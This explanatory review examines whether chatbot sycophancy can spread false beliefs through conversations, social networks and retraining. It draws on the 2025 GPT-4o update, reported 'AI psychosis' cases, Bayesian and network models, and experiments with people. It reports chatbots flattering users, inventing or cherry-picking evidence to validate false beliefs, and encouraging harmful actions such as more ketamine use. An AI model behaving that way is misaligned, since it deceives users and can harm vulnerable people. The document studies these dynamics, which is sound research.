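# Can AI agreement spread through social networks and shift collective beliefs? Models and evidence

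## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate what a user says, whether or not the user is right. Chatbots such as ChatGPT show it to varying degrees. A chatbot may give reasons to doubt a vaccine to a user who mentions doubts about it, and reasons to trust the same vaccine to a user who calls it safe. This may do little harm within one conversation, but people who use chatbots also talk to one another, and AI companies train new models partly on what people write. A belief that a chatbot has affirmed could reach people who never asked the chatbot about it, and could later appear in the training data for new versions of the chatbot. The question is whether this happens, and whether it can make whole groups of people more confident in false beliefs.

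Researchers took up the question after a product update went wrong in 2025 and several reports that year described users who had come to believe very strange things.

### Why chatbots agree, and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is largely a by-product of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The model first learns from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often give good marks to responses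 they find agreeable and engage more with agreeable chatbots. An answer that goes along with a mistaken user can therefore outscore one that corrects the mistake, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

The best-known example of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

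OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The small number of users who tried the update before the release seemed to like it, which suggests that a company cannot find this fault by asking users whether they are satisfied. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Both statements concern the model's behaviour, and neither contains data on whether anyone's beliefs changed during those few days.

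ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. How often users meet sycophancy depends a good deal on the subject. An Anthropic analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from its model Claude, but in 38% of those about spirituality.

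### The reported cases

Chandra and colleagues retell newspaper reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was "trapped in a false universe". He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots were being sycophantic, but kept spiraling. A delusional spiral is a stretch of conversation in which a user's confidence in a false claim keeps rising. The press also calls it "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis.

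Brooks later helped found a support group, the Human Line Project, which had around 200 members when Michigan Public (2026) reported on it in January. The group also collects cases. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300, and the group's founder, Etienne Brisson, later told Futurism the count was 350. Not all the cases involve ChatGPT. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim, with no earlier psychosis or mania, who had a crisis while talking to Grok, a rival chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also cite reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

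The 350 cases are hard to interpret because they come from people who found a support group. The true number is surely higher, but it could be many times higher and still be small relative to more than a billion users. It is also not always clear which way the causation runs. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical center involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Some of them may already have been falling ill, with the chatbot making their condition worse.

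The cases are even weaker evidence that false beliefs *spread*, because these people seem to have been alone in holding them. Torres cut himself off from the people he might have persuaded, and Chandra and colleagues list withdrawal from social circles as a common symptom. James, another member of the support group, had friends who knew he was excited about an AI project but not how absorbed in it he had become.

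### Three loops

There are at least three feedback loops between people and AI, though writers often refer to "the feedback loop" as if there were only one. Evidence for one loop is not evidence for the others.

In the **conversation loop**, the user states a view, the AI affirms it, and the user restates it more confidently. This happened in the Torres and Brooks cases, and Chandra and colleagues show with a mathematical model that it can happen even to a perfectly rational user.

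In the **sharing loop**, the user tells other people about the belief the chatbot affirmed, and they respond with agreement or questions. A friend who says "that sounds right" adds to the confidence the chatbot began to build, but one who asks for the evidence may undo it.

In the **retraining loop**, a company trains an AI on what people say after the AI's earlier output has influenced them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, describe AI systems that take in beliefs they helped to generate, which makes original information hard to tell apart from recycled information. The GPT-4o episode resembles this loop but isn't quite an instance of it, because the model learned from users' ratings to agree more, not to hold any particular opinion about vaccines or the universe.

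A claim about collective belief needs more than the conversation loop, because a purely agreeable chatbot pushes each user further in the direction that user already leans. If everyone in an evenly divided town used such a chatbot, people on both sides would grow more confident, but nobody would change sides and the town's average opinion would stay the same. For the town as a whole to move towards error, the two sides must be affected unequally. Users on the wrong side might talk more or be more persuasive, the chatbot might affirm one side more readily, or a retrained model might pick up the majority's opinion and repeat it to everyone. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

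### Log-odds

It is often easier to follow a changing belief in log-odds than in probability. If a person gives a claim the probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*L* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
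| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

A log-odds of zero means a person is undecided, and the sign shows which way they lean. The step from 99% to 99.9% is slightly larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%, though much smaller in probability, and it takes about as much contrary evidence to reverse.

The main advantage of log-odds is that evidence can be added up. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Suppose a user assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Each independent endorsement then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the user's log-odds. Starting from 50%, seven endorsements bring the odds to 128 to 1, or a little over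 99%. But if the chatbot would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the correct ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the user should stay at 50% after any number of endorsements.

### DeGroot averaging and influence weights

The usual starting point for groups is a model that statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, each person replaces their belief with a weighted average of their own belief and those of the people they listen to. Acemoglu and colleagues write this as *p*(*t*+1) = *T p*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) lists everyone's beliefs in round *t* and each row of the table *T* holds one person's listening weights, which sum to one.

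Suppose that Ruth, Tom and Olga have each tested the same number of wells in their district and estimated the share that is contaminated. When revising her estimate, Ruth gives 80% of the weight to her current one and 10% to each of the others'. Tom and Olga each give 60% to their own and 40% to Ruth's.

| Round | Ruth | Tom | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 78 | 60 | 48 |
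| 2 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 60 |
| 3 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 65.3 |
| Long run | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Tom's belief after the first step, for example, is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60. The three end up agreeing. People in this model always do if everyone can reach everyone else through a chain of listening and the beliefs do not cycle.

The final 70 is a weighted average of the three starting estimates, and each person's share in it is their influence weight. The group must reach the same final estimate whether we calculate it from today's beliefs or tomorrow's. A person's influence weight must therefore equal the sum of the weights each listener gives them, including the person themselves, with each multiplied by that listener's own influence weight. For Tom this means *w*(Tom) = 0.1 × *w*(Ruth) + 0.6 × *w*(Tom), which makes his influence weight a quarter of Ruth's. Olga's is the same as Tom's. Since the three must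 sum to one, Ruth has 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each, and 2/3 × 90 + 1/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 20 = 70.

With three equally good samples, the best combined estimate is the plain average, 50. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between a group's final belief and that best estimate. Here the gap is 20 points, and it exists before any chatbot is involved, only because two people give Ruth's opinion more weight than her evidence justifies.

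An agreeable chatbot's effect on the group depends heavily on whom it encourages. If it moves Ruth up by 9 points before the conversation starts, the whole group ends 6 points higher. The same push to Olga raises the group by only 1.5 points.

Averaging also keeps the final belief within the range of the starting ones, here 20 to 90. It can spread Ruth's error to Tom and Olga, but it cannot make the group more extreme than Ruth was. It also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If all three start 10 points too high, the final belief will be 10 points too high as well.

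### The amplification factor

A spiral requires an error that grows. The amplification factor is the number by which each round multiplies an error in the long run, so errors grow only when it is above 1. With a factor of 0.9, about 35% of an error remains after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. With a factor of 1.1, the error is 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds and 117 times after fifty.

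Growth of this kind can look harmless for a long time. A user who starts at log-odds of 0.1 in favour of a false claim gives it a probability of 52.5%. If the log-odds grow by a factor of 1.1 per round, that probability reaches only 56% after ten rounds, but 75% after twenty-five and 99% after forty.

Errors can still build up when the factor is below one, because a chatbot may add a new nudge each round. If each round multiplies the error by 0.9 and adds a nudge of size *u*, the error settles at *u* / (1 − 0.9), or ten times the nudge. With a factor of 0.99, it settles at a hundred times the nudge.

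When several people influence each other, the amplification factor is a property of the group. Suppose Tom and Olga now talk to each other. Alone, each would lose a tenth of any error per round because ordinary experience corrects it, but each now also adds a fifth of the other's error to their own. The update matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). If both start with an error of one unit in the same direction, each has an error of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 in the next round. If their errors are in opposite directions, each has an error of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The larger number, 1.1, is the pair's amplification factor, which mathematicians call the spectral radius of the matrix. Because it is greater than 1, an error they share grows each round, even though each would have recovered alone.

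The result depends heavily on whether Olga's belief adds to Tom's own or displaces part of it. If it displaces part of it, so that the rows are (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), the factor is 0.9 and the errors die out. A model will therefore tend to produce spirals if it assumes that people treat a friend's agreement as fresh evidence, but not if it assumes that they average their beliefs. This assumption affects the result before the modeller has looked at any data.

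### Polarization, false consensus and isolated errors

The same pair can illustrate three group outcomes that people often confuse. With the rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), the shared error grows and the disagreement shrinks, which leads to a **false consensus**, where everyone confidently agrees on something untrue. If 0.2 is changed to −0.2, so that each person moves away from the other's view, the disagreement grows by a factor of 1.1 per round while the shared error fades, and the result is **polarization**. If Tom and Olga never speak, but each has a chatbot that multiplies their own error by 1.1, the result is **isolated errors**, which may concern different subjects.

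Polarization, false consensus and isolated errors would look different in a survey. In a polarized population, half the people might be 99% confident in a claim and half 1% confident, for an average of 50%. Under a false consensus, nearly everyone would be about 99% confident, and an outsider could easily mistake the consensus for knowledge because so few people disagree. Isolated errors would hardly show up. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". A million people in delusional spirals would be a very serious harm, but if one believes in a false universe and another in a mathematical breakthrough, public opinion on any given question barely moves. The cases reported so far look most like isolated errors.

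Models differ in which outcome they can produce. Acemoglu and colleagues note that earlier models with stubborn or unusually influential people often end in lasting disagreement. In their own model, everyone converges on a single belief, which may still be wrong. The simulated users of Chandra and colleagues end up at opposite extremes without meeting, so a population can become sharply divided without social ties. An experiment in which chatbots drive people on opposite sides of an issue further apart is evidence for polarization and, at least on that issue, some evidence against a false consensus.

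## How repeated agreement can move one user's belief

Most of the reported cases look like isolated errors, so we first need to explain how one user's belief can escalate with nobody else involved. Chandra and colleagues model one user, one chatbot and one fact. The user in their model reasons perfectly, so the escalation does not require a user who is gullible or ill.

### One round of conversation

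The user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she gives "vaccines are dangerous" a probability of 70%, she voices that view in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of data, such as two of the day's headlines about vaccines. Each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. The chatbot does not know which is true.
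3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π it is sycophantic, and gives whichever headline best supports what the user just said, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it is impartial, and truthfully reports one of the two headlines at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from there.

As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement that puts π between 50% and 70%. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

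The user in the basic version is naive, meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. She therefore considers an alarming headline 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by 1.5. This adds about 0.41 to her log-odds, and a reassuring headline subtracts the same amount, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Eleven more alarming headlines than reassuring ones raise her belief that vaccines are dangerous to 98.9%, and twelve more raise it to 99.2%.

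Her belief grows more extreme without any attempt to persuade her, because her own opinions affect which headlines she sees. Suppose she is at 60% for "dangerous" and the chatbot is always sycophantic. She voices that view 60% of the time, so 60% of the headlines she gets are alarming. From an impartial chatbot she would expect only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). She takes the excess for evidence, becomes more confident, voices the view more often and gets still more alarming headlines. Near 50%, her log-odds grow by a factor of about 1.2 per round on average, so the amplification factor is above 1 even with no second person involved.

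### How often the naive user goes wrong

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim at any point. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising with π, reaching one half at π = 1, where the headlines don't depend on the truth and the user is as likely to become confident in the false claim as in the true one.

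The model's rules also imply a tipping point. If *q* is the user's current belief in the false claim, the next headline supports that claim with probability π*q* + 0.4(1 − π). When *q* is above 0.4 + 0.1/π, this probability is more than one half, and the average reply strengthens her belief in the false claim. When *q* is below that level, the average reply weakens it.

| π | Tipping point | Chance of reaching 99% in the false claim |
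|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The chances in the last column come from the standard random-walk formula and assume a conversation with no time limit. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers most of them slightly. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reran the simulation and found a rate of roughly 45% at a high level of sycophancy, which fits well with these chances.

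The result at π = 0.1 is weaker than it sounds because the simulation counts users who reach 99% confidence in the false claim by chance and then drift back. There is no tipping point at that level, since even a user who was certain of the claim would get more reassuring headlines than alarming ones. Lasting delusion requires π above about one sixth. The measured rates are well above that, if they measure the same thing as π.

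Invented claims can mislead people even without flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents its claims at random. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level of π above zero. Calculation for π = 1 shows that about 23% of users pass 99% confidence at some point in 100 rounds of random replies, compared with half of users who get sycophantic replies. Random replies are as likely to move a mistaken user back toward the truth as further from it, whereas sycophantic replies reinforce her mistake.

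### Allowing the chatbot only true facts

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things, for example by making it look up and cite its claims. In the model, the sycophantic chatbot must then choose between the two real headlines. If both are reassuring, it has to report a reassuring one, whatever the user has just said.

This helps a lot. When vaccines are safe, both headlines are reassuring 36% of the time and both are alarming 16% of the time, so the chatbot can choose between a reassuring and an alarming headline only in the remaining 48%. Even if it is sycophantic in every round, the user's tipping point rises from 50% to 71%, and her long-run chance of reaching 99% confidence in the false claim falls from 50% to about 15%. At π = 0.5, that chance falls from 31% to about 6%.

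The rate of spiraling doesn't fall to zero because the user is still wrong about how the chatbot chose the headline. She assumes it was picked at random, when it may be the only alarming headline of the day. In the simulations, the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly finds that a rational person who sees only examples that fit her hypothesis grows more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

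### Warning the user

The other remedy is to tell users that chatbots flatter. The informed user knows exactly how the sycophantic chatbot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She initially considers every value of π equally likely, and after each reply she updates both her estimate of π and her belief about vaccines.

The effect is easiest to see in a user who knows that π is 0.5 and has just said that vaccines are dangerous.

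| User and chatbot | An agreeing reply multiplies her odds by | A contradicting reply divides them by |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user, either chatbot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Informed user, chatbot that invents | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Informed user, chatbot limited to facts | 1.38 | 1.71 |

When the chatbot can invent things, it can easily agree with the user whether or not she is right, so an informed user gives agreement little weight. She would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to go from 50% to 99% confidence, compared with 12 for the naive user. She still gives a contradiction full weight, because only an impartial reply would contradict her.

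In the simulations, the informed user spiraled into delusion much less often than the naive one at every level of sycophancy (π). Konigsberg found that the informed user's rate of delusion was effectively zero at a high π. But Chandra and colleagues found it significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upwards, because the informed user soon recognizes sycophancy in a chatbot that agrees nearly every time. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to her because its agreement is sometimes honest, so she is right to give it some weight.

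The paper compares this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to produce can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is fair but limited at a threshold as high as 99%. A user who starts at 50% and has a correct model of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, a general theorem about likelihood ratios, and holds however long the conversation lasts. The rate can be somewhat higher at individual levels of sycophancy (π). The title's phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" therefore covers both users who wrongly trust the chatbot, who go wrong up to half the time, and users who understand it, who go wrong perhaps one time in a hundred.

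Real users who have heard about sycophancy may not be informed in this sense. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical and others accepted it. One participant described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

An informed user talking to a factual chatbot, which combines the two remedies, spirals less often than a naive user but, surprisingly, more often than an informed user whose chatbot can invent things. Her rate is significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suspect that she is slower to detect selection among true facts because it leaves less evidence than invention. The table suggests a second reason. A true headline carries information even when the chatbot picked it to flatter her, so she should let it move her belief further, and she then needs only 15 agreeing replies to reach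 99%. Factual chatbots also teach her the truth faster, so this result is not an argument against them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, much like a person who has stopped talking to anyone else. If she also sees one honest headline from another source for every reply, her tipping point with a chatbot that is always sycophantic and makes things up rises from 50% to 60%. With five such headlines per reply, the tipping point disappears. At π = 0.5, two per reply are enough to remove it. A person who reads the news or has a doctor is therefore much safer than the simulated user, provided that she gives those sources as much weight as the chatbot.

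The model also assumes that every round gives her new, independent evidence. In a real conversation, the tenth affirmation often repeats the reasons given in the first. If twelve replies all rest on one study, a careful user should count the study once and stop at 60%, but someone who counts it twelve times will reach 99% without any new information. Whether people treat repeated agreement as independent evidence is a question for experiments.

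I doubt the 50% starting point fits the reported cases. Chandra and colleagues note that a user who starts out leaning towards the truth spirals less often, and that the comparisons between conditions stay the same. But the rates fall sharply. With an always-sycophantic chatbot, a user who starts at 40% for the false claim has a 26% chance of ending up certain of it. At 23% the chance is under 3%, and at 12% it is less than one in a thousand, because a user who starts out doubtful mostly voices her doubts, and the chatbot affirms them. Eugene Torres presumably started well under 12% for the idea that he was living in a false universe.

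A user who doubts an idea could still be persuaded if she raises it more often than her belief in it would predict. Someone excited by a possible mathematical discovery, for example, may mention it in every message while still thinking it unlikely. If the chatbot affirms it each time and the user takes each reply as impartial, 23 replies are enough to raise her belief from 1% to 99%. What a user chooses to talk about may therefore matter more than her initial belief, but the model links the two.

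Real people can be more robust than an ideal reasoner, although Chandra and colleagues describe theirs as an upper bound on human robustness. An ideal reasoner moves as far as the evidence seems to warrant, and many people move less. Someone who gives each reply a third of its proper weight needs 34 net agreeing replies instead of twelve. Underweighting replies is a reasoning error, but it protects against flattery. The model does show that a mistaken belief about where the replies come from is enough to cause a spiral, even without an error of logic.

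Finally, the fact at issue in the model has only two possible values, so every reply counts for one side or the other. Real delusions often grow in stages, from "this is an interesting pattern" to "this will break all encryption", and each stage can seem a small step from the last. A model with a single yes-or-no question can't represent this progression.

### Sycophancy that grows with approval

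The model so far keeps π fixed throughout the conversation, but Paul Gallacher's *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* (2026) lets it change. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes Gallacher's approach as a coupled feedback model, in which the user's satisfaction affects the chatbot's sycophancy, which in turn affects the user's belief. The coupling speeds up the spiral, and a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone setting it up that way.

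The coupling matters because it can lower the tipping point below a user's current belief. At π = 0.2 the tipping point is 90%, so a user at 70% will on average drift back towards the truth. But if her pleased reactions raise π to 0.5 while she is still at 70%, the tipping point falls to 60% and the average reply moves her further into error.

How realistic this is depends on how quickly a chatbot can adapt. In the GPT-4o episode, users' approval changed the model only through retraining. Within a conversation, a chatbot could adapt only by using what the user has already written or a stored memory of earlier chats.

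Sycophancy may not depend on user satisfaction. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), nobody rewards agreement, but sycophancy still arises because answers that confirm what a user expected receive less scrutiny than answers that surprise her. This makes it safer to shade an answer towards her existing view, even though she knows the company's policy. If this mechanism matters in practice, removing users' ratings from training would not be enough to remove sycophancy.

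### An equation with two stable states

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti had earlier written down the conversation loop as a single equation, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026). It follows the user's log-odds *L*, which are positive when she leans towards the delusional view:

d*L*/d*t* = *aL* + *r*₁(1 + e^(−*L*)) − *r*₂(1 + e^*L*)

The left side is the speed at which her belief changes, and mathematicians call the right side the drift function. The two *r* terms describe the user without a chatbot. She slips towards the delusional view at rate *r*₁ and recovers from it at rate *r*₂, so her probability of holding it settles at *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). The term *aL* is the chatbot's contribution, which pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength *a* is the product of the echo gain, which measures how strongly the chatbot mirrors her view, and the flattery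 gain, which measures how strongly she responds to being mirrored. If either gain is zero, the chatbot has no effect on her belief.

When both rates equal *r*, the drift is *aL* − 2*r* sinh *L*. For small *L*, sinh *L* is close to *L*, so the drift near the undecided state is about (*a* − 2*r*)*L*. Any small lean therefore shrinks back towards zero if *a* is below 2*r*. If *a* is above 2*r*, a small lean grows until the sinh term, which increases exponentially for large *L*, balances *aL*. The user then settles in one of two stable states, one on each side of the undecided state.

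How extreme those states are depends on *a*. With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is *a* = 1, and solving the equation gives the following.

| Strength of feedback *a* | Where a user leaning towards the delusion settles |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10.8 | 99% |

Just above the threshold, the user is thus only moderately convinced. Reaching the 99% that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic takes nearly eleven times the threshold strength. The values of *a* in Ghosh and colleagues' illustrations are mostly between 1.5 and 2.5, where the user still has real doubts, although they write of unshakeable delusional convictions.

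The equation also offers an explanation for why a mistaken belief can be hard to reverse. Ghosh and colleagues include outside evidence as a constant push towards the truth, equal to the average authenticity of the sources times the importance the user gives them. With *a* = 2, a push of 0.5 lowers the user at 90% only to about 87%, and she returns to 90% when it stops. A push above about 0.9 removes the delusional state altogether, and she comes to favour the truth. She continues to favour it even if the evidence then stops, because the chatbot now affirms the truth. On this account, a little contrary evidence spread over a long period may achieve almost nothing, while the same evidence delivered together could change her belief.

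That argument relies on honest sources. A sycophantic chatbot that selects true evidence to suit the user pushes her towards whatever she currently believes, which adds to *a* in the equation. Even a user who is immune to flattery can be trapped this way if she trusts the citations. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the factual sycophant is harder to counter than the one that hallucinates, while Chandra and colleagues found the reverse for naive users. Much of the disagreement comes from the set-up, since Ghosh and colleagues give their hallucinating chatbot sources that on average point towards the truth, a generous assumption about a chatbot that makes things up.

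They also suggest that a user can test a chatbot for sycophancy by opening several separate conversations from a neutral position, then leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot gives evidence for whichever side the user leans toward, it may be sycophantic.

Nobody has measured *a*, *r*₁ or *r*₂ in a real user, so we can't use the equation to tell whether today's chatbots are above the threshold. In the equation, the chatbot's push also grows in proportion to the user's confidence, without limit, whereas in the model of Chandra and colleagues, one reply can never add more than 0.41. Both models have a tipping point, but the stable states depend on Ghosh and colleagues' choice to balance a push that grows steadily against a pull that grows exponentially.

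### A clinical account of the same loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychiatric practice to describe a similar loop. The title refers to a condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Two of the researchers work in UK mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania. In their account, the user looks for information that fits what she already believes, and the chatbot validates it in a fluent and confident tone. Her strengthened belief then carries into the conversation and shapes the chatbot's next replies. A model like Gallacher's needs this adaptation within a conversation.

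One study simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot, each played by a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each conversation began with the user complaining that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The simulated users had different degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's paranoia in the next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.450).

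These coefficients show that user and chatbot influence each other, but that alone doesn't establish a spiral. If the coefficients were the off-diagonal entries of an update matrix like the one for Tom and Olga, paranoia would grow only if each speaker also kept more than about 59% of their own paranoia from one round to the next. The simulation also used the same model as user, chatbot and judge, and some chatbots had instructions to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues accept that we can learn little about human thinking from simulated users, and treat the result as a reason to run controlled studies.

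Their clinical observations are more useful for judging who is at risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a naive user who gave each reply twice its proper weight would reach 99% confidence after six more agreeing replies than disagreeing ones. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so lose chances to check their ideas against other people's. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more often isolated and lonely, so they have fewer of the outside sources that would raise their tipping point.

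Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative, and they do not know how common the loop is among patients or in the general population. They expect it to affect most people more subtly, and perhaps for different reasons. Emotional attachment to a chatbot is prominent in the reported crises, but they cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which users' beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious predicted the shifts less well.

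## What experiments with people find about agreeable AI

Experiments on agreeable chatbots seem to contradict each other. In several, people come out of a short chat more extreme or more certain than people in a comparison group. In the broadest one, people who start out leaning in opposite directions end up closer together. The results conflict partly because some researchers compared an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot, some with a standard one, and some with a deliberately critical one.

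The measured effect of an agreeable chatbot depends heavily on what it is compared with. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her brother might rate herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right if she hadn't talked to a chatbot. If an agreeable chatbot would raise her rating to 5.2 and a critical one would lower it to 4, the difference between the two is 1.2 points, but the agreeable chatbot accounts for only 0.2 of that.

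### A standard chatbot compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's choices in 30 decisions. They recruited about 1,500 US adults in March 2026. The tasks came from an earlier study by other researchers, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that favoured a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, and how far to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

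Participants each completed ten tasks, in which they read a problem and said which way they were leaning. In about a third of their tasks, they then decided straight away. In the others, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and they normally stated their leaning in their opening message. The chatbot had standard instructions written to imitate ChatGPT, and in half of the chats it was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

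The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up and had another AI model record which ones the chatbot raised. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument favoured the side the user leaned towards.

They then measured, in standard deviations, the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. A standard deviation describes how widely people's choices in a task usually vary.

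| Condition | Share of arguments favouring the user's leaning | Gap between opposite-leaning users |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Standard chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| Extra-sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The standard chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving towards the middle by roughly the same amount. If it had pushed people further the way they already leaned, the gap would have widened, which is called divergence. The extra-sycophantic chatbot removed most of the convergence, so sycophancy does push people apart, but the gap was still no wider than without a chatbot.

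The estimated gap between the groups narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened by a nearly significant amount in only one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Results for moral decisions did not differ clearly from those for other kinds. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because three of the tasks offered only two options, and in those tasks anything that makes choices more random also narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with participants' stated certainty, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

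Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge. Only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The survey had asked them about sycophancy just beforehand, which may have made them more pessimistic, but the order of the questions is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

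Convergence eases concern about polarization more than concern about false consensus, because two people who both move towards the chatbot's answer will agree more whether or not it is right. In this experiment the chatbot was often right. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and the standard chatbot reduced people's errors on them by 0.12 standard deviations. The other 23 had no correct answer, but people still became more confident that they had chosen well. Their guesses about what other participants would choose also became more alike. If a chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer, these effects would make people more likely to agree on it and more confident in it.

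### Political attitudes

People may hold political views more firmly than a plan for dividing $3. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such views with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with the ordinary GPT-4o, a version told to validate their views, or a version told to question them, while a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

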